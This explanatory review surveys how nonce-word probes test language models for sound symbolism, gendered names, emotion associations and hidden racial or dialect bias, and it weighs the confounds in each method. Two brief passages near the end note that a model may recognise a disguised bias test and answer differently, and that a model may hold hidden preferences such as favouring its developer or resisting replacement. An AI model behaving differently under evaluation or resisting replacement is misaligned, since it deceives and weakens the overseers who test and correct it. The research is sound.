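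An invented alphabet would be a more thorough test. A researcher could replace each letter with a new symbol, explain how the symbols sound, and ask about the resulting words, which would no longer look like real English words. However, a capable model could translate the symbols back into English letters before judging a word, and the researcher would not notice if the translation didn't appear in its output.

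Unfamiliar letters can also make a task harder. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tests how well models can infer the features of a language from text, and uses a cipher to stop them from recalling facts about languages they recognise. The cipher lowered accuracy by 15.2 percentage points for Gemma 4 and by 14.5 for Qwen3.6. On 15 languages that none of the models could identify, where there was little to recall, it still lowered accuracy by 8.1 and 7.5 points. About half of the usual drop therefore came from something other than lost recall. The ordinary text may have contained clues to a language's family or region, or enciphered text may be harder for the models to process.

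A weaker size preference in an invented alphabet would be ambiguous in the same way. To interpret it, a researcher would need a comparison task in the same symbols, such as identifying which of two words contains a given vowel. If the model could still do this task but no longer preferred "mal" for the larger object, that would suggest the preference had depended on the familiar letters.

### Editing the training text

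All these tests examine a finished model and try to infer what it learned from. A more direct approach is to train new models on text that lacks one of the suspected sources. Researchers call this controlled rearing, by analogy with raising animals in a controlled environment.

*Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (2025) studies a choice in English grammar. A speaker can say "gave her the book" or "gave the book to her", and people tend to put the shorter phrase first. A language model could learn this preference from sentences of this type or from a wider tendency in English to put short phrases before long ones. The researchers trained small models on text without any sentences of this type, and the short-first preference still emerged. The wider tendency must therefore contribute, although direct examples matter too.

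To test size symbolism, researchers could train one small model on ordinary text, a second on the same text without any discussion of sound symbolism, and a third on a version in which every size word had a random new spelling. If the preference for "a" remained without the discussions but disappeared with the new spellings, it would come from the size words. If it remained after both changes, it might come from other words or from invented names. Sato and Sasano used this respelling technique in their research on letters.

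Nobody seems to have published this experiment for size. One obstacle is that small models may show no size preference even after training on normal text, in which case removing a source could not change the result.

### Intervening inside the model

Researchers can also test the pronunciation explanation by changing a model's internal numbers. They already have good evidence that a model trained only on text can represent pronunciation. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) trained a classifier to identify a word's sounds from its embedding in a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2. The classifier identified the correct sounds for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% when the embeddings were random.

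Since information can be present without being used, McLaughlin and colleagues then changed it. The classifier supplied a direction in the embedding space for each sound. They asked the model for words that rhyme with "leet" and altered its embedding E according to

E′ = E + c(μ − ξ),

where ξ is the direction for the vowel of "leet", μ is the direction for the vowel of "bed" and c sets the strength of the change. As c increased, the model switched from rhymes with the first vowel to words with the second. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that a related method can steer the larger model Gemma 3 27B from one family of rhymes to another.

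These directions might still represent spelling, because most English rhymes are spelled similarly, but one finding suggests that they represent more. McLaughlin and colleagues traced the rhyming to one component of the network, which passes on information about the target word. When they decoded its output for "clean", they found a Hindi token pronounced like "een", and for "plush" they found an Arabic token for "sh". The three scripts share no letters, so the component appears to carry at least approximate information about sound.

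The model's arrangement of the vowels partly resembles a phonetician's chart. Front and back vowels fall on different sides, and within each group most vowels are ordered by how open the mouth is. But an open "a" lies near the closed end of the front vowels, and the vowel of "fit" is out of place too. These vowels sound similar to the two that the mil/mal test compares, so a model that linked this arrangement to size might not reproduce the human pattern.

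The equivalent experiment for size would be to shift "mil" toward "mal" in the same way and ask the model how large the object is. Nobody appears to have done this. The result would be convincing if the shift also affected size judgments more than unrelated ones, such as whether the object is old, and if a shift toward the letter "a" without its sound had less effect. Nonce words also pose a technical problem, because the rhyming experiment used single-token words, and a word such as "zil" may consist of several tokens.

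Jeong and colleagues found connections between vowels and sizes in their attention analysis, but they did not test whether altering those connections changed the answers, so the analysis does not show that the answers depend on them.

### Learning from sound

A model that accepts recordings could in principle have learned what large and small things sound like. If it had, its judgments should depend on the same acoustic features as people's. Tsai and colleagues tested this for roundness. For each pair of nonce words, they compared the difference in people's ratings with the difference between the two recordings on each of ten acoustic measures.

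Spectral tilt, which describes how quickly a sound's energy falls off from low to high frequencies, best predicted people's ratings, with a correlation of 0.43. For the eight models, the highest correlation with any measure was 0.10, for the way loudness rises and falls, which matters less in people's ratings. The models that accept images rated the roundness of visible shapes almost exactly as people did, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.97, so they had the concept of roundness but had difficulty connecting it with speech.

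Some apparent successes in this study came from the model favoring one answer regardless of the word. MiniCPM-o called "bouba" round in 90% of trials, but it also called "kiki" round in 84%. Kouwenhoven and colleagues guard against this bias by counting a pair as correct only if the model matches both the rounded and the jagged shape correctly. A model that always answers "round" would get no pairs correct under this rule, even though ordinary scoring would mark half its answers correct.

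To test the size association, a researcher could slightly raise or lower the resonances of a recorded "mal", so that it remained clearly the same word. The model's size judgment should shift with the resonances if it had learned the association from sound, and stay the same if it merely recognised the word or the vowel.

On the present evidence, look-alike words cannot fully explain the results from the commercial models in Zhao's study. When Zhao randomly split each contrast's carriers into two groups, the two sets of results matched closely, with reliabilities between 0.79 and 0.92 (1 is perfect). Recall of published ratings is ruled out for the same models. A letter–meaning regularity and a recited general rule both remain possible, and the regularity is simpler because it doesn't require the model to recognize the experiment. Pronunciation could also explain the results, but although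 text models can represent sounds, nobody has shown that they use them to judge size. There is little evidence so far that models with audio input learn sound symbolism from sound.

### Circular comparisons

Researchers now often use language models to help write, label and score tests of other language models. Some of these uses are harmless. For example, Tsai and colleagues had a model extract the chosen option from free-form replies, and it agreed with human readers on all 500 replies they checked in each experiment. Using models this way becomes a problem when a model's own preferences help determine what counts as a correct answer.

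In LEX-ICON, Jeong and colleagues had four language models read the dictionary definitions of 8,052 real words and propose labels such as "big" or "small". They kept only the labels on which all four models agreed and discarded the other 67%. One of the four, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also among the models they tested. This gave it an advantage, because words it interpreted in an unusual way were unlikely to remain in the test. The nonce words do not have this problem, because their labels came from human ratings of other words.

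Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Zhao's nonce words, and another Claude model was among the three that rated them. The minimal pairs reduce the risk of bias from this overlap, since any general peculiarity of a carrier affects both of its words. But Claude may have favoured carriers in which a letter's usual association is especially clear. Zhao also used models to help choose the questions in the first spoken experiment, keeping the wording on which the three models agreed most. For 20 of the 40 contrasts in the second spoken experiment, however, Zhao wrote the question and the prediction without consulting the models, and listeners made the predicted choice in 65.9% of answers.

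Comparing models with people is the best protection against circular results, but it shows only that they give similar answers. Zhao argues that the associations do not come from English vocabulary, because native speakers of four other languages shared them and listeners with better English did not show them more strongly. That argument is reasonable for the listeners, but the models could still have learned the same associations from English vocabulary, or from text written by people who already had them.

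In Zhao's printed test, each contrast appeared in two carriers. The contrast sometimes had a larger effect on the models' answers in one carrier than in the other, but these differences correlated only weakly with those in people's answers (0.27). So although models and people agreed well about the letters, they agreed poorly about the effect of the rest of the word. We would expect this if the carriers evoked different look-alikes in models than in people, though random variation in both sets of answers would also lower the correlation.

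### Whether a regularity is already an association

Even if further experiments confirmed the simplest explanation, that a model prefers "mal" only because "a" is slightly more common in written words for large things, researchers would still disagree about whether the model associates "a" with largeness.

One view is that a link between vowel and size learned from surface statistics is clearly an implicit association. The link affects a model's judgments about words it has never seen, without anyone having stated it, and an implicit association requires nothing more. If implicit tests of people also reflect what has often occurred together, it would be odd to call the result an association only in people.

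Research on perception gives this view some support. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave GPT models text descriptions of pairs of colours, tones, tastes or other sensations and, after providing three example ratings, asked how similar each pair was. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six modalities. For GPT-4, the correlation was 0.92 for pitch, 0.84 for colour and 0.57 for spoken consonants. GPT-4 also rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as people do.

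The human data sets for pitch and consonants were new, so the models could not have memorised them. The researchers also shifted the frequency of each note slightly to check that GPT-4 was not recalling the frequencies of standard notes, and the correlation rose to 0.95. GPT-4 had also been trained on images, but its correlation was no higher when it judged pictures of the colours (0.77) than when it read their names (0.79). Marjieh and colleagues conclude that language contains a good deal of information about perception, and that the models' performance sets a lower bound on how much. They connect this with research on people blind from birth, who can have a rich understanding of colour through language.

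The opposing view is that an association of this kind must involve perception. Sidhu and Pexman, for instance, reserve the term "sound symbolism" for links that arise from the sounds themselves. A printed table of letter counts would also show "a" more often in words for large things, but we would not say that the table associates vowels with size. On this view, Marjieh's models reproduce a description of human perception that people have left in writing. GPT-4's explanations fit that reading. Its explanations for consonants referred to articulation 78% of the time and often used terms such as "fricative" and "bilabial", which it could have learned from any phonetics textbook. Shifting the frequencies of the notes does not rule out textbook knowledge either, because a model that has learned the rule that an octave doubles the frequency can still apply it approximately.

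A psychological association affects behavior even when it doesn't help with the task. For example, people sort words more slowly when "mil" shares a response key with an elephant. A table of counts has no effect on anything else, so the table example doesn't settle whether a model has such an association. If reversed pairings disrupted a model's sorting in a similar way, its link between letters and size would do more than a table can, even if the link came entirely from text. That seems a fair standard for calling the link an association, and it doesn't require perception. Calling it "sound symbolism" would be a stronger claim about its source, which the published results do not establish for any text model.

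The distinction matters when vocabulary and perception suggest different associations, as with the Japanese words that use "p" for round things. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that Japanese speakers showed the strongest bouba/kiki effect in a study of 25 languages, while Japanese image models did not show the expected pattern. People seem to rely on the sound and models on the vocabulary, but the comparison is inconclusive because the method used on the models requires a clear separation between "sharp" and "round" adjectives, which the Japanese models lacked.

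Korean allows a similar test for size, because "a" can mark smallness in Korean sound-symbolic words, but Korean speakers don't rate nonce words with "a" as small. A researcher could give a model new nonce words in Korean script and ask about their size. If the model called the "a" words small, it would probably be following Korean vocabulary. If it called them large, those sound-symbolic words could not be the reason, and the researcher would still have to find out whether the model was relying on pronunciation, other languages or what linguists have written.

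## Beyond size: gender, emotion and social bias

Researchers have also used nonce words to test whether models associate word forms with gender, emotions and many other meanings. The method works only for associations with a word's form (its letters, sounds, length or resemblance to other words), because a nonce word has no established meaning.

### Invented names and gender

English first names meet this condition because women's names end in a vowel more often than men's do. Cai, Duan and colleagues (*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, 2023) tested whether chatbots apply the pattern to names they have never seen. They gave an early version of ChatGPT and an open model called Vicuna 16 sentence openings, such as "Although Pelcra was sick" or "Although Pelcrad was sick", and recorded the pronouns in the continuations. Each model completed each opening 1,000 times.

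ChatGPT used a feminine pronoun for 71% of the names ending in a vowel and 25% of those ending in a consonant. For Vicuna, the figures were 40% and 2%. Vicuna used fewer feminine pronouns, but the ending had at least as strong an effect on its choice. A final vowel multiplied the odds of a feminine pronoun by about 7 for ChatGPT and roughly 30 for Vicuna.

The purpose of this task is less obvious than that of the mil/mal question, because each prompt contains only one name and never mentions gender. *MacBehaviour* (2024), which introduces software for running such experiments, reports the same effect with names like "Corla" and "Corlak" in GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna.

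Cai and colleagues tested for memorisation by leaving out items that the original human studies had printed as examples, and the pattern remained. Memorised items are therefore an unlikely cause, but the training data could still have included the general rule about women's names. The simplest explanation is that "Pelcra" ends like Laura and Sandra. The result shows that a model can link a nonce word to a social category when real names mark that category in their spelling, but not what else the model associates with women.

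### Emotion ratings

Miyakawa, Matsuhira and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Agree with Humans on Emotional Associations to Nonsense Words?*, compared GPT-4 with 120 native English speakers on 272 nonce words of one syllable. The human answers came from an earlier study by Sabbatino and colleagues. Participants saw four words at a time and picked the ones they associated most and least with an emotion such as joy. Each word's score was

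(number of "most" choices − number of "least" choices) / number of appearances,

which the researchers then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A word with 15 "most" and 3 "least" choices in 24 appearances would score 0.5 before rescaling.

GPT-4's scores correlated with people's at an average of 0.40 across six emotions, from 0.26 for surprise to 0.47 for disgust. When Sabbatino's team split the human answers in half, the two halves correlated at 0.69. A simpler program that the team trained on the emotions of real words reached 0.17.

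GPT-4's explanations relied heavily on real words that looked similar, connecting "juy" with "joy", "roice" with "rejoice" and "voathe" with "loathe". Miyakawa and colleagues suggest that disgust had the highest correlation because more of the nonce words resembled words for disgusting things, as "groose" resembles "gross". People seem to make similar connections, since both they and GPT-4 gave "juy" a joy score of at least 0.95.

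The prompt told GPT-4 to explain its thinking before answering, which may have encouraged it to search for similar words. Its explanations also may not describe what determined its choices. The words were not minimal pairs, so the study can't show whether anything besides similar words influenced those choices.

### A vocabulary invented by GPT-4

In *Iconicity in Large Language Models*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 invent the words itself. The prompt described a fictional South American tribe, the Tubar, whose language was "iconic", meaning that the sound of a word hints at its meaning. For each of 68 meanings, GPT-4 first described a suitable sound and then made up a word. For "movement" it produced "Looana", with the explanation that long, gliding vowels suggest something continuous. The researchers ran the procedure once in Czech and once in German, producing two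 vocabularies.

They then showed 672 Czech and German speakers two real words and an invented translation of each, and asked them to match each word to its translation. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Who matched the words | Vocabulary from Czech prompts | Vocabulary from German prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Czech speakers | 66.7% | 65.8% |
| German speakers | 68.7% | 72.5% |
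| GPT-4 | 75.1% | 80.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5% | 82.2% |

In an earlier experiment with the same method, Czech speakers matched real Turkish words correctly 57.3% of the time, Japanese words 60.0% and Hindi words 60.9%. GPT-4's invented words were therefore easier to guess than real words from these unfamiliar languages. People and another company's model could also interpret the invented words, so their meanings were not private to GPT-4.

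However, the prompt explicitly mentioned sound symbolism, so GPT-4 may have applied rules from the linguistic literature. Marklová and colleagues doubt that the models relied only on this literature, because they did not cite it when explaining their matches. That is weak evidence, since a model can follow a rule without citing it.

Word length also helped. People and models tended to match short words with short words and long words with long ones, and similarity in length was often the best predictor of a correct answer for the models. GPT-4 once matched the Czech word for "again" with "éró" on the grounds that both were short and simple. Length is part of a word's form, so matching by length still meets the condition for a nonce-word probe, but it doesn't involve vowels.

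### Why race and occupation are out of reach

None of these tests could reveal whether a model associates a race with an occupation. To detect that link, a researcher must give the model some sign of both, and "mil" and "mal" indicate neither. If a model chose "mal" as the word for a surgeon, the reason might be the vowel or the word's resemblance to "malpractice", but it couldn't be the surgeon's race, because nothing in the question indicates one.

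An invented surname can carry social meaning if it resembles the real surnames of a particular group. One that ends in "-ski" looks Polish to many readers, just as "Pelcra" looks like a woman's name.

### Sorting words and making decisions

The word-sorting task names the groups without openly asking about them. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study that introduced the task, also tests decisions. In one example, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. When recommending a Black and a white candidate for two jobs, it was more likely to suggest the Black candidate for secretary and the white candidate for executive. Across eight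 models, the decisions showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

Bai and colleagues also measured how well GPT-4's sorting predicted its decisions. The odds of a discriminatory decision rose by a factor of e^0.986, or about 2.68, with each one-point increase in the sorting score. If the odds were even at a score of 0 (no leaning), the chance of a discriminatory decision would be 73% at a score of 1 (fully stereotyped). But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its sorting may have influenced its decisions. The researchers also caution that the two tasks closely mirror each other.

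*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports similar results for seven somewhat newer models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. The models showed no bias when asked openly, but in the sorting task most tended to put "transgender" with negative words and "cisgender" with positive ones, in both English and Spanish.

One possible reason for the gap is that the group words are ambiguous in a bare list, where "black" could be a colour. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that when the context was ambiguous, models trained to follow human values were less likely to represent race in the early stages of processing than versions without that training. They suggest that the model's safeguards fail to take effect as a result.

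Apsel and Jones's results for individual stereotypes support the same conclusion. Written reasoning reduced the association between race and guilt more than any other, but it hardly changed the scores for skin tone. Apsel and Jones note that "dark" and "light" have negative and positive meanings unrelated to people. A model that puts "dark" with unpleasant words may be responding partly to the word's associations with night and gloom, so the score does not measure only associations with people.

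### Judging speakers by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested associations with a social group without naming it. They adapted the matched-guise technique, in which linguists play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. The researchers put texts in African American English or Standardized American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up", into sentences like "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the models' probabilities for the next word.

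If "lazy" had a probability of 0.004 after the first text and 0.002 after the second, the ratio would be 2 and its natural logarithm 0.69. A positive average over many pairs means the model associates the word more with African American English. The study tested 12 versions of five models on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, and also on unpaired tweets.

The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with African Americans were all positive when the prompt named the group, but all negative when it contained only the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose training included human feedback. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the average rating of the adjectives for the named group rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For the dialect, the average was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, not a significant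 change.

The researchers then had the models judge defendants in imaginary trials where the only evidence was a short text by the defendant. The models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in the standard dialect. For defendants already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of the African American English cases and 22.8% of the standard dialect cases.

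Hofmann and colleagues used Appalachian English and artificially garbled text to test whether models respond negatively to any unusual text. They found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against errors could adequately explain their results. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports, in a related check, that German dialect text was much more predictable to the models than randomly altered text, so they seem to have processed it as more than noise.

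Like a minimal pair, a matched pair of tweets keeps the meaning the same and changes the form. But real speakers use the forms in the tweets, and the training text contains many judgments about those speakers.

| Test | What the researcher leaves out | What remains | What a leaning can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mil/mal | Dictionary meaning and any mention of people | Letters, sounds, look-alike words and the idea of size | A link between form and size |
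| Pelcra/Pelcrad | A real name and any mention of gender | The name's ending | A link between form and gender |
| Word sorting | An open question about the groups | Group names and words with a clear meaning | A link between a group's name and those words |
| Matched dialects | The group's name and, in paired texts, any difference in meaning | Grammar, vocabulary and spelling | A link between a way of writing and judgments of the writer |

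### Criticism and newer results

The gap between open and hidden bias does not always appear. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), which used the same technique, all the models described African Americans unfavourably even when the prompt named the group.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the paired tweets on 12 traits, including intelligence and politeness. Ratings generally differed more between the dialects when a model was given both tweets together than when it rated them separately. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about 52%. Bai and colleagues had likewise found less bias when GPT-4 considered one person at a time.

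Kondapally and colleagues also labeled each tweet with its dialect and found that this increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model in side-by-side ratings. They present this result as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. But Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and had the models rate the tweet instead of its writer. Some of the largest differences in these ratings were in articulation and incoherence, traits that partly describe how closely a text follows standard English.

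Effects may be much smaller when a model has relevant facts to consider. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite real complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles that suggested different ages, regions, levels of education and social positions. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev) then decided whether each customer should receive money. The models slightly favoured customers whose style suggested they were older, college-educated or of higher status, but no gap exceeded 0.5 percentage points on new complaints. Changes to the relevant facts had 49 to 387 times as much effect as changes in style.

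Half a point is not negligible here, because according to the prompt only 2.6% of such complaints had led to a payment. The study shows that an effect measured on a single tweet may be a poor guide to decisions based on a full case, but it does not refute the findings on dialect, because Priest did not test African American English.

Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of cases. Priest broke this variation down for only one model, Jev. Consistent effects of the suggested writer explained about 1.6% of the differences between versions. Most of the rest came from which model had done the rewriting, the wording, the order of the options and random variation, so a changed answer alone does not establish bias.

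Jessica Hullman raises a broader objection in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a blog post about an early version of the sorting study. Hullman argues that a model learns so many associations from text that later training cannot keep the unwanted ones out of its responses to every possible prompt. Finding a prompt that exposes one is therefore unsurprising, and the size of the effect depends on which prompts the researcher samples. Hullman suggests asking how likely a task is to occur in real use. By that standard, ranking job applications matters more than writing "Julia" or "Ben" after a list of words.

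It is also unclear how hidden these associations are. Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own answers for bias, and it mostly found none. But according to *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its word pairings as soon as it was asked how it might be wrong. Bai and colleagues say that an indirect test does not establish whether anything in a model is conscious or unconscious, and warn against comparing a model's scores with human ones.

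### Giving a nonce word a meaning

A researcher could try to combine the two approaches by giving invented groups nonce words as names. They might tell the model that the Mals recently immigrated to a country where the Mils have lived for centuries, then ask which group a hotel's cleaner and manager each probably belong to.

The main advantage of invented names is that the researcher controls what the model is told about each group. The training data contains nothing about Mals, so the model can't draw on employment statistics or stories about a particular people. The researcher can change one detail at a time, such as wealth, religion or date of arrival, and see which one affects the answer. Swapping the names also separates the effect of the name from the effect of the description. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.74 that the cleaner is an immigrant when the immigrants are called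 Mals, and 0.66 when they are called Mils. The average, 0.70, is 20 percentage points above an even split, and that difference comes from the description. The name shifts the result by 4 points in either direction.

But the description restores the cue that the nonce word was supposed to remove. The model may associate immigrants with cleaning jobs because of its training text about real immigrants, with "Mal" serving only as a label for that familiar category. A capable model may also recognise the story as a disguised question about prejudice and answer as carefully as it would about a real group. If the researcher makes the description vaguer to avoid these problems, the model has less basis for favouring either group, and any remaining preference may come from the names.

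No published study seems to have tested social bias with nonce words in this way. The closest case is Marklová and colleagues' work with the imaginary Tubar tribe, although they were not studying bias. When early prompts named no region or used a fantasy setting, GPT-4 often invented words that closely resembled the language of the prompt, such as "zvířeto" from the Czech "zvíře" (animal). They found that naming a region prevented this, so a single detail about an imaginary people changed the words GPT-4 invented for them. The tribe's name was not entirely new, since Tubar is also an extinct language of northern Mexico.

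Invented first names allow a subtler version of the test, in which only the spelling suggests a gender. A researcher could replace Julia and Ben with Pelcra and Pelcrad and ask who should lead the workshop on weddings. The prompt would not mention gender, but the effect would be smaller. Suppose a model is 40 percentage points more likely to give this workshop to someone it treats as a woman than as a man. ChatGPT's use of feminine pronouns for the two kinds of name differed by 46 points, so the expected difference between Pelcra and Pelcrad would be only about 0.46 × 40 = 18 points. A null result could mean the model has no stereotype or the names did not indicate gender clearly enough.

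### Size effects and a model's values

A preference for "mal" is evidence of a social bias only if biased models are more likely to have it than unbiased ones. Suppose 80% of models with a racial bias choose "mal", and so do 80% of models without one. Learning that a model chose "mal" then multiplies the odds that it is biased by 0.80/0.80 = 1, so the odds don't change. There is no known reason for the two percentages to differ.

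Even if size effects and social bias tended to occur in the same models, one would not necessarily be evidence of the other. Bai and colleagues found that larger models tended to have higher bias scores, and in Zhao's study of letters the commercial models had more consistent associations than the open ones. More capable models may learn more of the regularities in their training text, including both links between vowels and size and stereotypes about people. Developers can also change the two separately, because training a model to treat job applicants equally need not change whether it judges "mil" or "mal" to be the larger table.

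The same reasoning applies to hidden preferences, such as a tendency to favour the developer's own products or to resist being replaced. To detect one, a researcher has to put the model in a situation where that preference could affect its answer, and asking it to name a table doesn't do that. For the same reason, a model that shows no size effect could still recommend the white candidate for the executive job.
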